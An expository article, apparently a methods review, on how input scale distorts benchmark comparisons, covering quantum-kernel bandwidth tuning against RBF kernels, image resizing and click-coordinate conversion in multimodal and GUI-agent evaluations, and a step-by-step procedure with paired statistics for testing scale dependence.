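Shaydulin and Wild call c, the factor that multiplies the data before encoding, a hyperparameter of the quantum kernel, meaning a setting that the researcher chooses before training. The multiplication looks like preprocessing, but for data with a known mean and standard deviation, one can always write the factor into the kernel's definition.

The RBF kernel shows that the distinction is partly a matter of notation. Since

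γ‖x − x′‖² = ‖√γ x − √γ x′‖²,

tuning γ has exactly the same effect as rescaling the data by √γ. Researchers routinely regard γ as part of the model and tune it.

Some quantum models learn the input scale during training. *Better than classical?* (Bowles, Ahmed and Schuld, 2024) studied one that multiplies each input by a trainable weight. Removing those weights changed its accuracy considerably on data with more features.

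A comparison that tunes γ but fixes c is unfair whether scale counts as preprocessing or as part of the model. Tuning γ amounts to rescaling the data to suit the RBF kernel, and the quantum kernel gets no such adjustment when c is fixed. Using the defaults for both doesn't solve the problem. *A Hyperparameter Study for Quantum Kernel Methods* (Egginger, Sakhnenko and Lorenz, 2023) lists 1/D and 1/(D × variance) as standard choices for γ, where D is the number of features. The second adapts to the number of features and their scale, whereas a fixed c = 1 adapts to neither.

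A researcher may still have a good reason to fix c, such as testing a method exactly as it was published. The result then applies to that version of the method and is only weak evidence about quantum kernels in general.

A more serious objection to equal tuning is the running time. Every new value of c requires the quantum computer to measure all the similarities again. Bhalgami estimates that 10,000 items would need about 50 million circuits, or 58 days at 0.1 seconds each, while the RBF kernel takes milliseconds. This is a reason to report running time alongside accuracy, since the number of settings tried doesn't show the difference. Leaving c untuned would instead make the quantum kernel look inaccurate, when its actual drawback is that it is slow.

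### Benchmarks with untuned or badly chosen scales

Even careful benchmarks can tune the quantum and classical models unequally. Bowles and colleagues tested 12 quantum models on 160 datasets, partly because so few papers reported negative results. They found 55 papers that mentioned quantum machine learning and "outperform" in the title or abstract. About 40% of these claimed that a quantum model beat a classical one, and only three found that it didn't.

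In tests by Bowles and colleagues, simple classical models outperformed the quantum ones. But the researchers tuned the RBF kernel over four values of γ, while one of the main quantum kernels had no adjustable scale. Its inputs always ranged from −π/2 to π/2, and the researchers tuned only C and the number of times the circuit repeated the encoding. In a follow-up on datasets with six features, they found that smaller inputs could improve the accuracy of some quantum models, and they suggested that they may have missed an important hyperparameter.

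This probably doesn't overturn the study's main conclusion. Another quantum kernel in the study, the projected kernel, did have a tunable scale, and the RBF kernel still ranked higher overall. A quantum kernel without entanglement ranked second, behind the RBF kernel. It had the same fixed input range as the entangled kernel it beat, so unequal scaling doesn't explain why it did better.

Siraj, Habib and Ruban (2026), in *Matched but Not Better*, made a more closely matched comparison on six medical datasets. Both kernels received the same four features and the same 25 splits of the data, and both were tuned. The quantum kernel's AUROC was on average 0.006 lower than the RBF kernel's, with a 95% interval from −0.017 to +0.004. This is better evidence of a tie than a non-significant difference, because the interval rules out an average gap of more than 0.02 in either direction. (They added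 the 0.02 margin after seeing early results, but the interval also lies well within the 0.05 margin they had set beforehand.)

When c was not tuned, AUROC fell to near chance (0.48 to 0.59). Siraj and colleagues had made this mistake in an earlier version of their software, which also fed unscaled features into the circuit and used an "entangling" step that created no entanglement. They now recommend that papers report the feature scaling, the bandwidth and how the bandwidth was chosen, including whether the best value lay at the edge of the search range.

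A quantum kernel that ties with the RBF kernel can still score below the best classical method. On data from a US health survey, the quantum kernel scored 0.700 and the RBF kernel 0.731, but logistic regression, a much simpler method, scored 0.777.

#### Angles that wrap around

For a quantum kernel based on rotations, Mahmoud and Kaabouch (2026) scaled each feature to between 0 and 2π in *Benchmarking Classical and Quantum Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection Across Multiple Datasets*, and stated that this prevented angles from wrapping around. Their correction of November 2026 explains that the scaling caused wrapping. The software doubles each angle, so values π apart produce the same rotation, and the smallest, middle and largest values of a feature become indistinguishable at that step.

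Rescaling the data to between 0 and π/2 improved the quantum models' F1 scores on two of the three datasets. It also made a feature-selection method appear more useful. With other settings matched, the method raised F1 by 0.05 to 0.08 in this smaller range but by only about 0.015 in the larger one.

Mahmoud and Kaabouch had also fitted the scaling and other preprocessing steps before splitting the data into training and test sets. Correcting the order changed F1 by up to 0.12 on the most unbalanced dataset, which supports Bhalgami's decision to refit the preprocessing in every fold.

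### Well-scaled quantum kernels resemble classical ones

Tuning c can rescue a quantum kernel's accuracy while removing the reason for using a quantum computer. For a small difference u between two rotation angles,

cos²(u/2) ≈ 1 − u²/4 ≈ exp(−u²/4),

so the simple quantum kernel becomes an RBF kernel with γ = c²/4. In the worked example, the two are almost the same up to c = 0.5 and separate only where similarities are small.

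Flórez Ablan, Roth and Schnabel (2025), in *On the similarity of bandwidth-tuned quantum kernels and classical kernels*, found that this also holds for more complicated circuits. They tested five encodings on three datasets and searched for the c with the best classification score. The best values were always small enough for the quantum kernels to closely resemble RBF kernels, and often small enough for a simple polynomial approximation to work too. The quantum and classical kernels also scored similarly. The best c on their main dataset decreased with more features, as the worked example would suggest.

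An earlier study, *Numerical evidence against advantage with quantum fidelity kernels on classical data* (Slattery, Shaydulin and colleagues, 2022), reached a similar conclusion using the geometric difference, which measures how far one kernel's predictions could differ from another's, whatever the labels are. If it is small, the classical kernel is guaranteed to do about as well as the quantum one or better. Slattery and colleagues tuned the quantum kernels to learn from a limited amount of data, then looked for the closest classical kernel of a related kind. The geometric difference between the two shrank as they added qubits.

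Bowles and colleagues found that most of their quantum kernels differed clearly from the RBF kernel on data with ten features. This may not contradict the earlier results, because those kernels had a fixed input scale. The projected kernel, the only one with a tunable scale, did resemble the RBF kernel. But it might have done so even with a fixed scale, because it applies an RBF kernel to measurements of the quantum state.

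The resemblance is an empirical pattern with exceptions, and Flórez Ablan and colleagues say it depends on the dataset. *Large-Scale Quantum Kernels for Hyperspectral Data Classification* (2026) found that tuned quantum kernels were very similar to classical ones on average but diverged at one problem size, where the quantum kernel also did better. The study used too few data splits to establish that the improvement was real. Bhalgami's positive control is a clearer exception. Its average quantum advantage was 0.153 at four features, though the advantage shrank to 0.006 at eight.

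Egginger and colleagues tried many settings on 11 datasets and found that the most accurate settings were very different from those with the largest geometric difference. A researcher who picks a scale to make a quantum kernel as unlike classical ones as possible may therefore end up with a poor classifier.

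## Image resolution and click coordinates in multimodal models

The provider's software, rather than the researcher, often sets the input scale for a multimodal model (a language model that accepts images as well as text) by shrinking large images. This removes detail and can make scores inaccurate on tasks that ask for a position in the image, such as where to click on a screenshot.

### From pixels to tokens

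A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To add an image to the sequence, software divides it into small squares called patches, and a network called the vision encoder turns these into image tokens. Anthropic's *Vision* guide, which documents the company's Claude models, counts one token for each patch of 28 × 28 pixels:

tokens = ⌈width / 28⌉ × ⌈height / 28⌉,

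where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. An image of 1,000 × 1,000 pixels costs 36 × 36 = 1,296 tokens. Doubling its width and height roughly quadruples the number of tokens and therefore the price, so providers set limits.

Developers handle images of different sizes in three main ways. The simplest is to resize every image to a fixed size, such as 336 × 336 pixels, which makes small print in a scanned document illegible. Tiling cuts a large image into pieces of a standard size and usually adds a small copy of the whole image for context. The encoder always works at a size it was trained on, but the edge of a tile may cut an object in two. A native-resolution model processes each image at its own size, using more tokens for larger images and shrinking only those above a limit, so its encoder must handle many different sizes.

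### What the providers' software does to a screenshot

Anthropic limits both the longer side of an image and its number of tokens. OpenAI publishes similar rules, based on patches of 32 × 32 pixels for its newer models and tiles of 512 × 512 pixels for some older ones. The table applies both companies' rules to a 4K screenshot (3,840 × 2,160 pixels) at the default settings.

| Model | Screenshot after resizing | Width of a 24-pixel icon |
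|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1,365 × 768 | 8.5 pixels |
| Claude models before 4.7 | 1,456 × 819 | 9.1 pixels |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,048 × 1,152 | 12.8 pixels |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2,576 × 1,449 | 16.1 pixels |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | 3,840 × 2,160 | 24 pixels |

The default image resolution can change from one model to the next. OpenAI's interface has a setting for image detail, which defaults to "auto". On GPT-5.4, "auto" means "high", which shrinks large images. On GPT-5.5, it means "original", which leaves most images alone. If an evaluator runs the same script on both models without specifying the setting, GPT-5.5 receives about 3.5 times as many pixels of this screenshot as GPT-5.4 does. This compares the two products fairly as people use them, but it doesn't show how much of any improvement comes from the network.

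Choosing "original" doesn't guarantee the same treatment either. GPT-5.5 shrinks an image that needs more than 10,000 patches, while later models keep the full size and reject the request if it needs more than 30,000. According to OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator*, a 6,000 × 6,000 image on GPT-5.6 needs 35,344 patches at "original" but only 2,500 after resizing at "high". If evaluation code counts a rejected request as a wrong answer, the score falls even though the model never received the question.

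Google's Gemini models have a token budget for each image. According to Google's *Media resolution* guide, Gemini 3 uses about 1,120 tokens by default and 280 at the "low" setting. The default budget for Gemini 3 and 4 differs considerably from that of earlier Gemini models.

These settings can have a large effect on a recent model's score. In *Choosing the Optimal Image Input Detail Level in LLMs*, Pola tested GPT-5.5 on MMMU-Pro Vision, a set of university-level questions whose text is part of the image. Accuracy was 79.0% at "auto" and 65.2% at "low", which shrinks every image to fit within 512 × 512 pixels. The low setting also cost more (5.1 cents per question against 4.5) because the model produced 1.6 times as much reasoning. Some of the text was presumably hard to read at that size, so the accuracy gap is probably larger than it would be with questions given as ordinary text.

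### Three reasons for a lower score

An image can be too small for a question, but its size also affects how large objects appear to a network. In 2019 Touvron and colleagues showed that testing an unchanged image classifier on larger images than it was trained on could raise its accuracy. During training, the software usually picked a random part of each photograph and enlarged it to the input size. During testing, it used most of the photograph, so objects appeared smaller than they had in training. Accuracy rose because enlarging the test images brought the objects closer to their size in training.

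A multimodal model may therefore score badly at a particular image size for three reasons:

- The image has lost details that the question requires.
- The details are still there, but the model handles images of that size poorly.
- The model answers correctly, but the evaluation code misinterprets the coordinates it returns.

If a model fails because an image is an unfamiliar size, that is a real weakness of the model, since a better one could answer from the same pixels. If the provider's software shrinks the image, the lost detail is a limitation of the product, because ordinary users would lose it too. If the evaluator shrinks the image unnecessarily, the score underestimates what the product can do. A coordinate conversion error in the evaluation code doesn't reflect the model's capability.

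### The same questions at twelve sizes

In *Res-Bench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on the same questions at 12 image sizes. They started from 13 existing benchmarks and kept only images more than 1,344 pixels in both width and height. They discarded questions that GPT-4o and InternVL-2.5 could both answer without the image. After a manual check, they had 1,200 items, 200 for each of six kinds of task. They then shrank every image to 12 sizes, with the longer side ranging from 112 to 1,344 pixels in steps of 112 pixels.

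Besides average accuracy, Li and colleagues report Spearman's correlation between size and accuracy, which is 1 if accuracy rises at every step, however slightly. They measure fluctuation with the absolute continuous error (ACE). If a₁ to a₁₂ are the accuracies from the smallest size to the largest,

ACE = |a₂ − a₁| + |a₃ − a₂| + … + |a₁₂ − a₁₁|.

The relative continuous error (RCE) is ACE divided by average accuracy. For both, Li and colleagues treat lower values as better.

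ACE doesn't distinguish between a model that benefits from more detail and one whose accuracy fluctuates. Accuracies of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 give an ACE of 0.2, and so do 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5. ACE equals the overall rise in accuracy from the first size to the last plus twice the sum of the drops between consecutive sizes. The last column of the table gives the sum of the drops, calculated from the published accuracies.

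| Model | Image handling | Accuracy at 112 pixels | Accuracy at 1,344 pixels | ACE | Sum of drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Not public | 0.420 | 0.595 | 0.201 | 0.013 |
| GPT-4o | Tiles | 0.423 | 0.567 | 0.157 | 0.007 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Native | 0.362 | 0.599 | 0.299 | 0.031 |
| Kimi-VL | Native | 0.369 | 0.573 | 0.226 | 0.011 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Tiles | 0.420 | 0.538 | 0.159 | 0.021 |
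| InternVL-2.5 | Tiles | 0.403 | 0.556 | 0.170 | 0.009 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | Tiles | 0.363 | 0.585 | 0.222 | 0 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | Fixed | 0.333 | 0.404 | 0.109 | 0.019 |

Most of the change that ACE measures here is improvement as the images get larger, although Li and colleagues conclude that a lack of robustness to resolution is pervasive. MiniCPM-o-2.6's accuracy never drops, yet its ACE is the third highest. Qwen2.5-VL has the largest sum of drops, but even its biggest single drop, 0.021, could be partly chance. If one answer in ten changes between two neighbouring sizes, the difference in accuracy over 1,200 items has a standard error of about 0.009, and the study includes 88 such comparisons.

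Li and colleagues report that native-resolution models reach higher peaks while tiling models are more robust. Qwen2.5-VL fits this pattern, but Kimi-VL has a lower peak than MiniCPM-o-2.6, a tiling model, and almost the same ACE. The study can't isolate the effect of image handling because it has only two native-resolution models and three openly available tiling models, and the models also differ in their training data and language networks.

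#### Lost detail explains much of the rise

How much size matters depends on the task. Li and colleagues fitted a straight line to all the models' results for each kind of task. From the smallest size to the largest, the line rises by about 0.02 for questions about an image's overall content and by about 0.46 for reading text. GPT-4o shows the contrast clearly:

| GPT-4o's accuracy | 112 pixels | 448 pixels | 1,344 pixels |
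|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a scene | 0.830 | 0.770 | 0.800 |
| Geometry | 0.293 | 0.293 | 0.315 |
| Questions about documents | 0.209 | 0.597 | 0.844 |
| Extracting key information | 0.016 | 0.457 | 0.710 |

A whole page of text is illegible at 112 pixels, so no model could do well on questions that require reading it. A benchmark's sensitivity to image size therefore depends heavily on how many of its questions involve reading. GPT-4o would have looked almost perfectly robust to image size on a benchmark of scenes.

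But lost detail cannot explain every result. On questions about image style, mPLUG-Owl3's accuracy was 0.39 at 112 pixels, 0.09 at 224 and 0.36 at 1,344. The 224-pixel image contains everything in the 112-pixel one, so the fall from 0.39 to 0.09 must have another cause, such as a tendency to choose a particular wrong answer or a problem with the format of the answers.

#### Adding pixels without adding detail

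Li and colleagues tried to separate the effect of losing detail from the effect of having fewer tokens. They put a blank border around small images, which adds tokens but no information. They also enlarged small images with DiffIR, a super-resolution network that fills in plausible detail. Judging by the scores without preprocessing, the model they tested was Qwen2.5-VL.

| Image given to the model | From 224 to 448 pixels | From 224 to 896 pixels | From 448 to 896 pixels |
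|---|---|---|---|
| Small image, unchanged | 0.445 | 0.445 | 0.532 |
| Small image with a border | 0.448 | 0.438 | 0.553 |
| Small image, super-resolution | 0.473 | 0.478 | 0.558 |
| Original shrunk to the larger size | 0.532 | 0.598 | 0.598 |

Adding a border raised accuracy by up to 0.021, but very wide borders lowered it slightly. Most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. Since a border contains no information, any real gain shows that the model had not made full use of the small image.

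Super-resolution helped more, but recovered only about a third of what the model lost when the images went from 448 to 224 pixels. Li and colleagues take this gain as a sign that super-resolution restores visual information. But a network can only guess at a blurred word, and the enlarged image also has larger objects and more tokens. In the last column, adding a blank border achieved most of the same gain. Enlarging the images with an ordinary resizing function would have shown how much the invented detail contributed.

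Training on several sizes is another possible remedy. Li and colleagues further trained a smaller Qwen model on 628 spatial reasoning images, each at all 12 sizes. Average accuracy on Res-Bench rose from 0.486 to 0.508, while RCE fell from 0.461 to 0.433. ACE barely changed (0.224 to 0.220), so most of the fall in RCE comes from the higher accuracy in its denominator. Accuracy rose most on the kind of task used in training, from 0.454 to 0.607. There was no second copy of the model trained on the same images at one size, so it is unclear whether the mixture of sizes or the extra training helped.

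### A collapse at 64 × 64 pixels

ContraSense, a benchmark from November 2026, provides better evidence that some models have trouble with small images even when those images retain the necessary detail. Lin, Su and colleagues (*Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, 2026) built it from generated pictures that contradict common sense, such as a black banana or a floating piano. Each picture is 1,024 × 1,024 pixels and comes with six multiple-choice questions about, for example, the objects' colours, number and positions.

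Lin and colleagues used full-size images for their main results and, in a separate test, shrank the images in steps and scored three models that handle image size differently. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which uses native resolution, scored 54.02% at full size and 8.68% at 64 × 64 pixels. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, which they describe as having a fixed input size, declined more gradually. GPT-4.1's score, 60.03% at full size, changed little.

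GPT-4.1's result implies that the smallest pictures still contain most of the information needed to answer the questions. This is plausible because Lin and colleagues had removed questions about small or minor objects. GPT-4.1 also can't have answered mainly from general knowledge, since the pictures contradict that knowledge. So lost detail explains at most part of Qwen's sharp drop, and the rest looks like a weakness at unfamiliar image sizes.

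The number of tokens may be part of the reason. With patches of 28 pixels, a native-resolution model gets 1,369 tokens from a full-size picture and only nine from a 64 × 64 one. GPT-4.1 uses tiles, and under OpenAI's pricing rules the same change reduces the count only from 765 to 255. Lin and colleagues suggest that GPT-4.1's training covered a wide range of image sizes. Both explanations could be true, but nobody outside OpenAI can check the one about training.

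The size of the drop also depends on the metric. A model gets credit for a picture only if it answers all six questions correctly. If its errors were independent and it answered each question correctly with probability p, its score would be p⁶. A fall in p from about 90% to 67% would be enough to reduce the score from 54% to about 9%. This fall in p is serious, but a model that answers two thirds of five-option questions correctly still recognises a good deal.

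Another scoring rule could exaggerate the effect. If the evaluation code finds no answer letter in a response, it records option A. When a model replies that the picture is too blurred to judge, the code therefore scores the reply as A, which is usually wrong. How often this happened at small sizes is unknown.

Both studies used models that are at least one generation old, and few people would send a 64-pixel image to a current model. For GPT-5.5 and its successors, the more relevant problem is fine detail in very large images, but Res-Bench stops at 1,344 pixels.

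### Clicking on a shrunken screenshot

Models that operate computers often work from screenshots. Given an instruction such as "open the settings", the model returns the position to click. Under the usual scoring rule, described in *GuirlVG* (Kang, Lei and colleagues, 2025), an answer is correct if the point lies inside the box that marks the target in the screenshot.

Suppose the software reduces a screenshot from 3,840 × 2,160 to 1,280 × 720 pixels, a factor of three in each direction. An icon 24 pixels wide shrinks to 8 pixels, and the model may fail to recognise it because of the lost detail.

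Suppose the model does recognise the icon, whose centre is at (1920, 1080) on the original screen. The correct answer is (640, 360), the icon's centre in the small image. The evaluation code has to multiply both numbers by 3 before comparing them with the target, which extends from (1908, 1068) to (1932, 1092). Otherwise, it marks a correct click as wrong. The same would happen to every 24-pixel icon except those in the extreme top-left corner, so even a flawless model would score close to zero.

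A weak model can score as low as one whose click coordinates were converted incorrectly. *DiMo-GUI* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists scores of 0.8% for GPT-4o and 1.6% for Qwen2-VL-7B on ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark of professional software on high-resolution screens. Nothing suggests that a conversion error caused these scores, but readers could not rule one out from the scores alone.

#### Pixels or thousandths

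Models also use different units for positions. The centre of the screen in the example has at least four correct descriptions:

| Convention | Centre of the screen |
|---|---|
| Pixels in the original screenshot | (1920, 1080) |
| Pixels in the resized screenshot | (640, 360) |
| Thousandths of the width and height | (500, 500) |
| Fractions of the width and height | (0.5, 0.5) |

The first two are absolute coordinates and the last two are normalised. When software resizes the whole screenshot, absolute coordinates should change in proportion (equivariance), while normalised ones should stay the same (invariance). Claude returns absolute coordinates in the resized image. Kumbhar, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards GUI Agents*, trained their model to use thousandths. Thousandths are slightly less precise, since one thousandth of a screen 3,840 pixels wide is almost 4 pixels, but that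 hardly matters for a 24-pixel icon.

Code written for one coordinate convention can misread another without raising an error. If it treats (500, 500) as pixels in the resized screenshot and multiplies by 3, the click lands at (1500, 1500), which is 420 pixels too far left and 420 pixels too low. That is still a valid position on the screen, so the mistake looks like an inaccurate prediction by the model.

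#### Getting the factor slightly wrong

To convert click coordinates correctly, an evaluator needs to know the exact size of the resized image. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* explains how this can go wrong. On earlier Claude models, a limit on tokens reduces a 1,920 × 1,080 screenshot to 1,456 × 819. An evaluator who considers only the 1,568-pixel limit on the longer side would calculate 1,568 × 882 instead. Code that used this wrong size would place a correct click on the centre of the screen 69 pixels too far left and 39 pixels too high. The errors would be twice as large near the bottom-right corner and almost zero near the top-left. The benchmark would therefore make the model look better at finding menus in the top-left corner than buttons at the bottom right.

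According to Anthropic, coordinates are most often misaligned because users overlook the token limit when both sides of an image are within the pixel limit. An A4 page scanned at 1,075 × 1,520 pixels is within the pixel limit but needs 2,145 tokens. The limit for the earlier models is 1,568, so the software shrinks the page to 924 × 1,307 and adds a 9-pixel strip at the bottom to complete the last row of patches. An evaluator who includes the strip in the image height when converting coordinates back to the original scan will place text at the foot of the page about 10 pixels too high, which is enough to miss a line of small print.

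A model upgrade can introduce the same error. Claude 4.7 and later models accept a 1,920 × 1,080 screenshot without resizing it. If an evaluator's code still applies the old coordinate conversion, it moves a correct click at the centre of the screen from (960, 540) to (1266, 712). The newer model then scores worse than the old one, even though it received a sharper image and found the target.

Anthropic's statement comes from advice to developers and concerns coordinates in general. Published corrections of benchmark scores for this reason seem rare, which could mean that evaluators seldom make the mistake or that they seldom notice it.

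It is safest for evaluators to resize each screenshot themselves before sending it, because they then know its exact size. Anthropic also offers a setting that rejects oversized images instead of shrinking them, and applies it automatically to screenshots sent through its computer-use tools. OpenAI advises users to resize images within the limits and convert the coordinates back. These steps prevent conversion errors, but the evaluator still has to shrink the image, so the icon in the example remains 8 pixels wide.

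Another idea is to state the screenshot's size in the prompt. Kang and colleagues tried this with a model they had trained to find items on screens. Accuracy on ScreenSpot, an easier benchmark, rose from 87.4% to 88.0% when they added the size during testing only. That is about eight more correct answers out of 1,272, which could easily be chance. When they also included the size during training, accuracy fell to 83.7%.

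### Recovering detail by zooming in

Cropping a screenshot can restore lost detail without changing the model. Wu and colleagues ask the model for a position in the whole screenshot, then cut out a region half the size around that position and ask again. They repeat this up to seven times, stopping early if the predicted position hardly changes.

If each crop is half as wide and half as high as the last, and the limit is still 1,280 × 720, the 24-pixel icon grows from 8 pixels in the first view to 16 in the second and 24 in the third. Each crop also requires a new coordinate conversion. Suppose the second view begins at (960, 540) on the original screen and measures 1,920 × 1,080 before shrinking. Multiplying a click at (640, 360) in this view by 1.5 and adding the starting position gives (1920, 1080) on the original screen.

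On ScreenSpot-Pro, the method raised OS-Atlas-7B's score from 18.9% to 49.7% and UGround-V1-7B's from 31.4% to 47.4%, without further training. OS-Atlas-7B improved on both text (28.1% to 65.2%) and icons (4.0% to 24.5%). Zooming probably doesn't account for the whole gain, because Wu and colleagues also run separate searches for text and icons and let the model choose between the two results, which gives it several attempts at each item. Still, the original 18.9% clearly understated what OS-Atlas-7B could find when it received the screen in smaller pieces.

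## How to test whether a score depends on input scale

To test whether a score depends on input scale, an evaluator has to change the scale, score the same system on the same items again, and rule out other explanations for any difference. The procedure has seven steps, and the early ones determine how to interpret the later ones.

### Origins in music, software testing and optimisation

Much of the method comes from research on music software. *A Simple Method to Determine if a Music Information Retrieval System is a "Horse"* (Sturm, 2014) tested three leading systems and found that they scored very well without using musical knowledge. Sturm calls a system a "horse" if it seems to solve a problem but relies on irrelevant characteristics of the data. The name refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s but was reacting to unintended cues from its questioners.

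Gouyon, Sturm and colleagues (2014), in *On Evaluation Validity in Music Autotagging*, applied the idea to software that detects singing. They trained three kinds of system on three music collections, then turned down randomly chosen frequency bands in the test recordings by up to 20 dB. They raised average F1 scores to between 0.89 and 1.00 by filtering the recordings a system got wrong until it got them right, and lowered its score to the level of guessing by filtering the recordings it got right. They could also make either system in any pair score significantly higher than the other.

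The filters did not change the correct answers. In a listening test, 152 people recognised whether an excerpt contained singing about 98% of the time, and filtering made no significant difference. However, Gouyon and colleagues chose which recordings to filter after seeing the system's answers. A search like this can move the score of any system that has enough borderline cases. It does not show how much the score would change if every recording passed through the same filter, which is the kind of effect a scale sweep measures.

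Software engineers use a similar technique called metamorphic testing, which T. Y. Chen and colleagues proposed in 1998 for programs whose correct output is hard to know. For example, a tester may not know the sine of 1.2 to ten decimal places, but sin(x) and sin(π − x) are equal, so a program that gives clearly different values for the two has a bug. Similarly, an evaluator can test for scale dependence on unlabelled data by counting how many answers change with the scale. This count doesn't measure accuracy, though, so a system that gives the same answer to every item would pass.

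*Benchmarking in Optimization* (Bartz-Beielstein, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) lists testing for invariance as one of the goals of benchmarking. Ideally, multiplying a problem's values by a constant or rotating the space of possible solutions should not change how well an algorithm searches. Some invariances follow from the algorithm's design. For example, an algorithm that only checks which of two solutions is better behaves the same if all values double. Other invariances are hard to establish by reading the algorithm, so researchers test them by experiment.

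### Step 1: List the changes that should not matter

The evaluator first lists which transformations should leave the score unchanged and which may change it. The list depends on the task. In *The "Horse" Inside*, Sturm (2016) gives the example of estimating a piece's tempo, where regular note onsets are relevant but the choice of instruments is not.

| Transformation | Score should stay the same | Score may change |
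|---|---|---|
| Turning a recording down | Transcribing speech | Telling a whisper from a shout |
| Mild filtering | Detecting singing | Judging the quality of a recording |
| Moderate change of speed | Recognising a rhythmic pattern | Identifying a dance style |
| Halving an image's width and height | Recognising a beach | Reading small print |

The evaluator should list the irrelevant transformations before seeing any results. An evaluator who has already seen them may be tempted to excuse their own system's failure by calling a transformation relevant, while counting the same failure against a rival. The list should also limit the size of each transformation, because turning a recording down slightly is harmless, but turning it down too far lets rounding destroy the speech.

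Gouyon and colleagues set two conditions for an "irrelevant transformation". People must give the altered item the same label as the original, and the altered test data must have a similar distribution of features to the training data. The researchers checked the second condition by training simple classifiers to tell training data from test data. The classifiers usually separated the altered test data from the training data about as well as they separated the original test data. This check is fairly weak because simple classifiers can miss differences that affect a more complex system.

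A large change of scale often meets the first condition but not the second. If a classifier fails on photographs four times larger than any in its training data, its original score may still be accurate for photographs of the usual size. The failure matters only if someone claimed the classifier works at other sizes.

### Step 2: Record the preprocessing

Bartz-Beielstein and colleagues point out that a benchmark arguably tests only one implementation of an algorithm, with particular library versions and compiler settings. The same applies to preprocessing, since two evaluators who both "resize to 224 pixels" may use different filters. The record should therefore include the file format, the decoder, each resizing function and its options, the order of the steps, and the version of every library.

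The record should also include default settings. Epoch AI compared four public programs that run the same set of science questions. The programs used different prompts and different default temperatures, ranging from 0 to 1. Temperature controls how random a model's answers are.

The record should also include which data were used to compute the normalisation statistics. Sturm and Flexer (2023), in *Validity in Music Information Research Experiments*, normalised 210 test recordings of ballroom music with the means and standard deviations of the 488 training recordings. In a scale sweep with a frozen model, the means and standard deviations must stay fixed. If the software recomputes them from the rescaled test data, the change of scale cancels out and even a model that is very sensitive to scale gets a constant score.

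A written record can be wrong, so it helps to save and compare the arrays that reach the model at two different scales. If they are identical, the sweep tests only the preprocessing. Users of a commercial model can't inspect these arrays, but the number of image tokens billed often indicates whether the provider resized the image.

### Step 3: Run a scale sweep

The evaluator now scores the frozen model at several scales. Scale is multiplicative, so it makes sense to space the values by equal ratios, for example ¼, ½, 1, 2 and 4 times the original volume. Each version should come directly from the original file, because shrinking an image twice adds a second round of resizing errors. The louder recordings need a number format that can hold them without clipping, or the scores will partly reflect clipping.

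Shrinking an image removes detail and makes the objects in it smaller. An evaluator can separate these effects by shrinking an image and then enlarging it to its original size, which restores the objects' size but not the lost detail. If accuracy recovers, the missing detail was not the main problem.

Scores can vary even when the input scale stays the same. Epoch AI tried several prompts and temperatures with one model on 198 questions and got average scores from 74% to 80%. The differences were not statistically significant, and scores varied by a similar amount when the setup stayed the same. An evaluator should therefore repeat the run at the original scale before attributing a difference of a few points to scale.

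#### What a sweep can miss

Gouyon and colleagues describe a hypothetical collection in which all the recordings with singing are loud and all the others are quiet. A system could then get a perfect score by measuring loudness alone. Suppose the two groups are equally large and have amplitudes of 0.8 and 0.2. The system learns a threshold of 0.5, halfway between them.

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
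| Original recordings | 100% |
| Test recordings at half volume, model frozen | 50% |
| All recordings at half volume, model retrained | 100% |
| All recordings at the same volume, model retrained | 50% |

Halving the volume reveals that the frozen model depends on input scale, because even the loud recordings drop to 0.4, which is below the threshold. A sweep that went no lower than 0.7 times the original volume would not have revealed this, since the loud recordings would still be above the threshold at 0.56.

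Retraining at half volume also fails to reveal the dependence on volume, because the system learns a threshold of 0.25. Rodríguez-Algarra, Sturm and Dixon (2019), in *Characterising Confounding Effects in Music Classification Experiments through Interventions*, warn that changing the training and test data in the same way may leave the link between the clue and the label intact, so they recommend changing only one. Their warning doesn't apply to the last row, because giving every recording the same volume removes the clue.

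#### When to retrain

Testing a claim about a training method, such as that it works whatever units the inputs are in, requires retraining, which adds random variation. On one random split of the ballroom recordings, Sturm and Flexer's best classifier based on Gaussian distributions had an average recall of 0.723 (the share of each dance style it identified, averaged over the eight styles), and their best nearest-neighbour classifier had 0.687. Over 1,000 random splits, the best Gaussian classifier beat the best nearest-neighbour classifier only about three times in five.

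An evaluator who retrains at several scales should use many splits, and keep the splits and random seeds the same at every scale. The evaluator can then compare scales within each split, which removes much of the variation between splits.

### Comparing two scales item by item

Suppose a model answers 500 questions about images, first at full resolution and then at half. Its accuracy falls from 70% to 66%.

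| | Right at half resolution | Wrong at half resolution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at full resolution | 320 | 30 | 350 |
| Wrong at full resolution | 10 | 140 | 150 |
| Total | 330 | 170 | 500 |

A paired comparison looks at the change on each item. Halving the resolution costs a point on 30 items, gains a point on 10 and makes no difference on 460. If b items become wrong and g items become right out of n, the average drop is (b − g)/n and its standard error is

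SE = √(b + g − (b − g)²/n) / n.

Here the drop is 20/500 = 0.04 and the standard error is √(40 − 0.8)/500 = 0.0125. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 1.5 to 6.5 percentage points.

Treating the two runs as independent gives a much wider interval. The standard error is then

√(0.70 × 0.30/500 + 0.66 × 0.34/500) = 0.0295,

and the interval runs from about −1.8 to 9.8 points. It includes zero, so the evaluator would find no clear effect. This calculation allows for the possibility that one run happened to get easier questions, which is impossible because both runs used the same ones.

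The evaluator can also calculate how likely such an uneven split of the 40 changed results would be if scale had no systematic effect. Each changed result would then be like a fair coin toss. The probability of at least 30 heads in 40 tosses is 0.11%, or 0.22% if we also count at least 30 tails. Gouyon and colleagues used the one-sided version of this test to compare two systems, counting only the recordings that exactly one of them got right.

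Testing more scales increases the chance that at least one result will look significant by accident. With ten independent comparisons and no real effects, the probability of at least one p-value below 5% is about 40%. A simple correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.5% for ten. The p-value of 0.22% would still be significant at that threshold.

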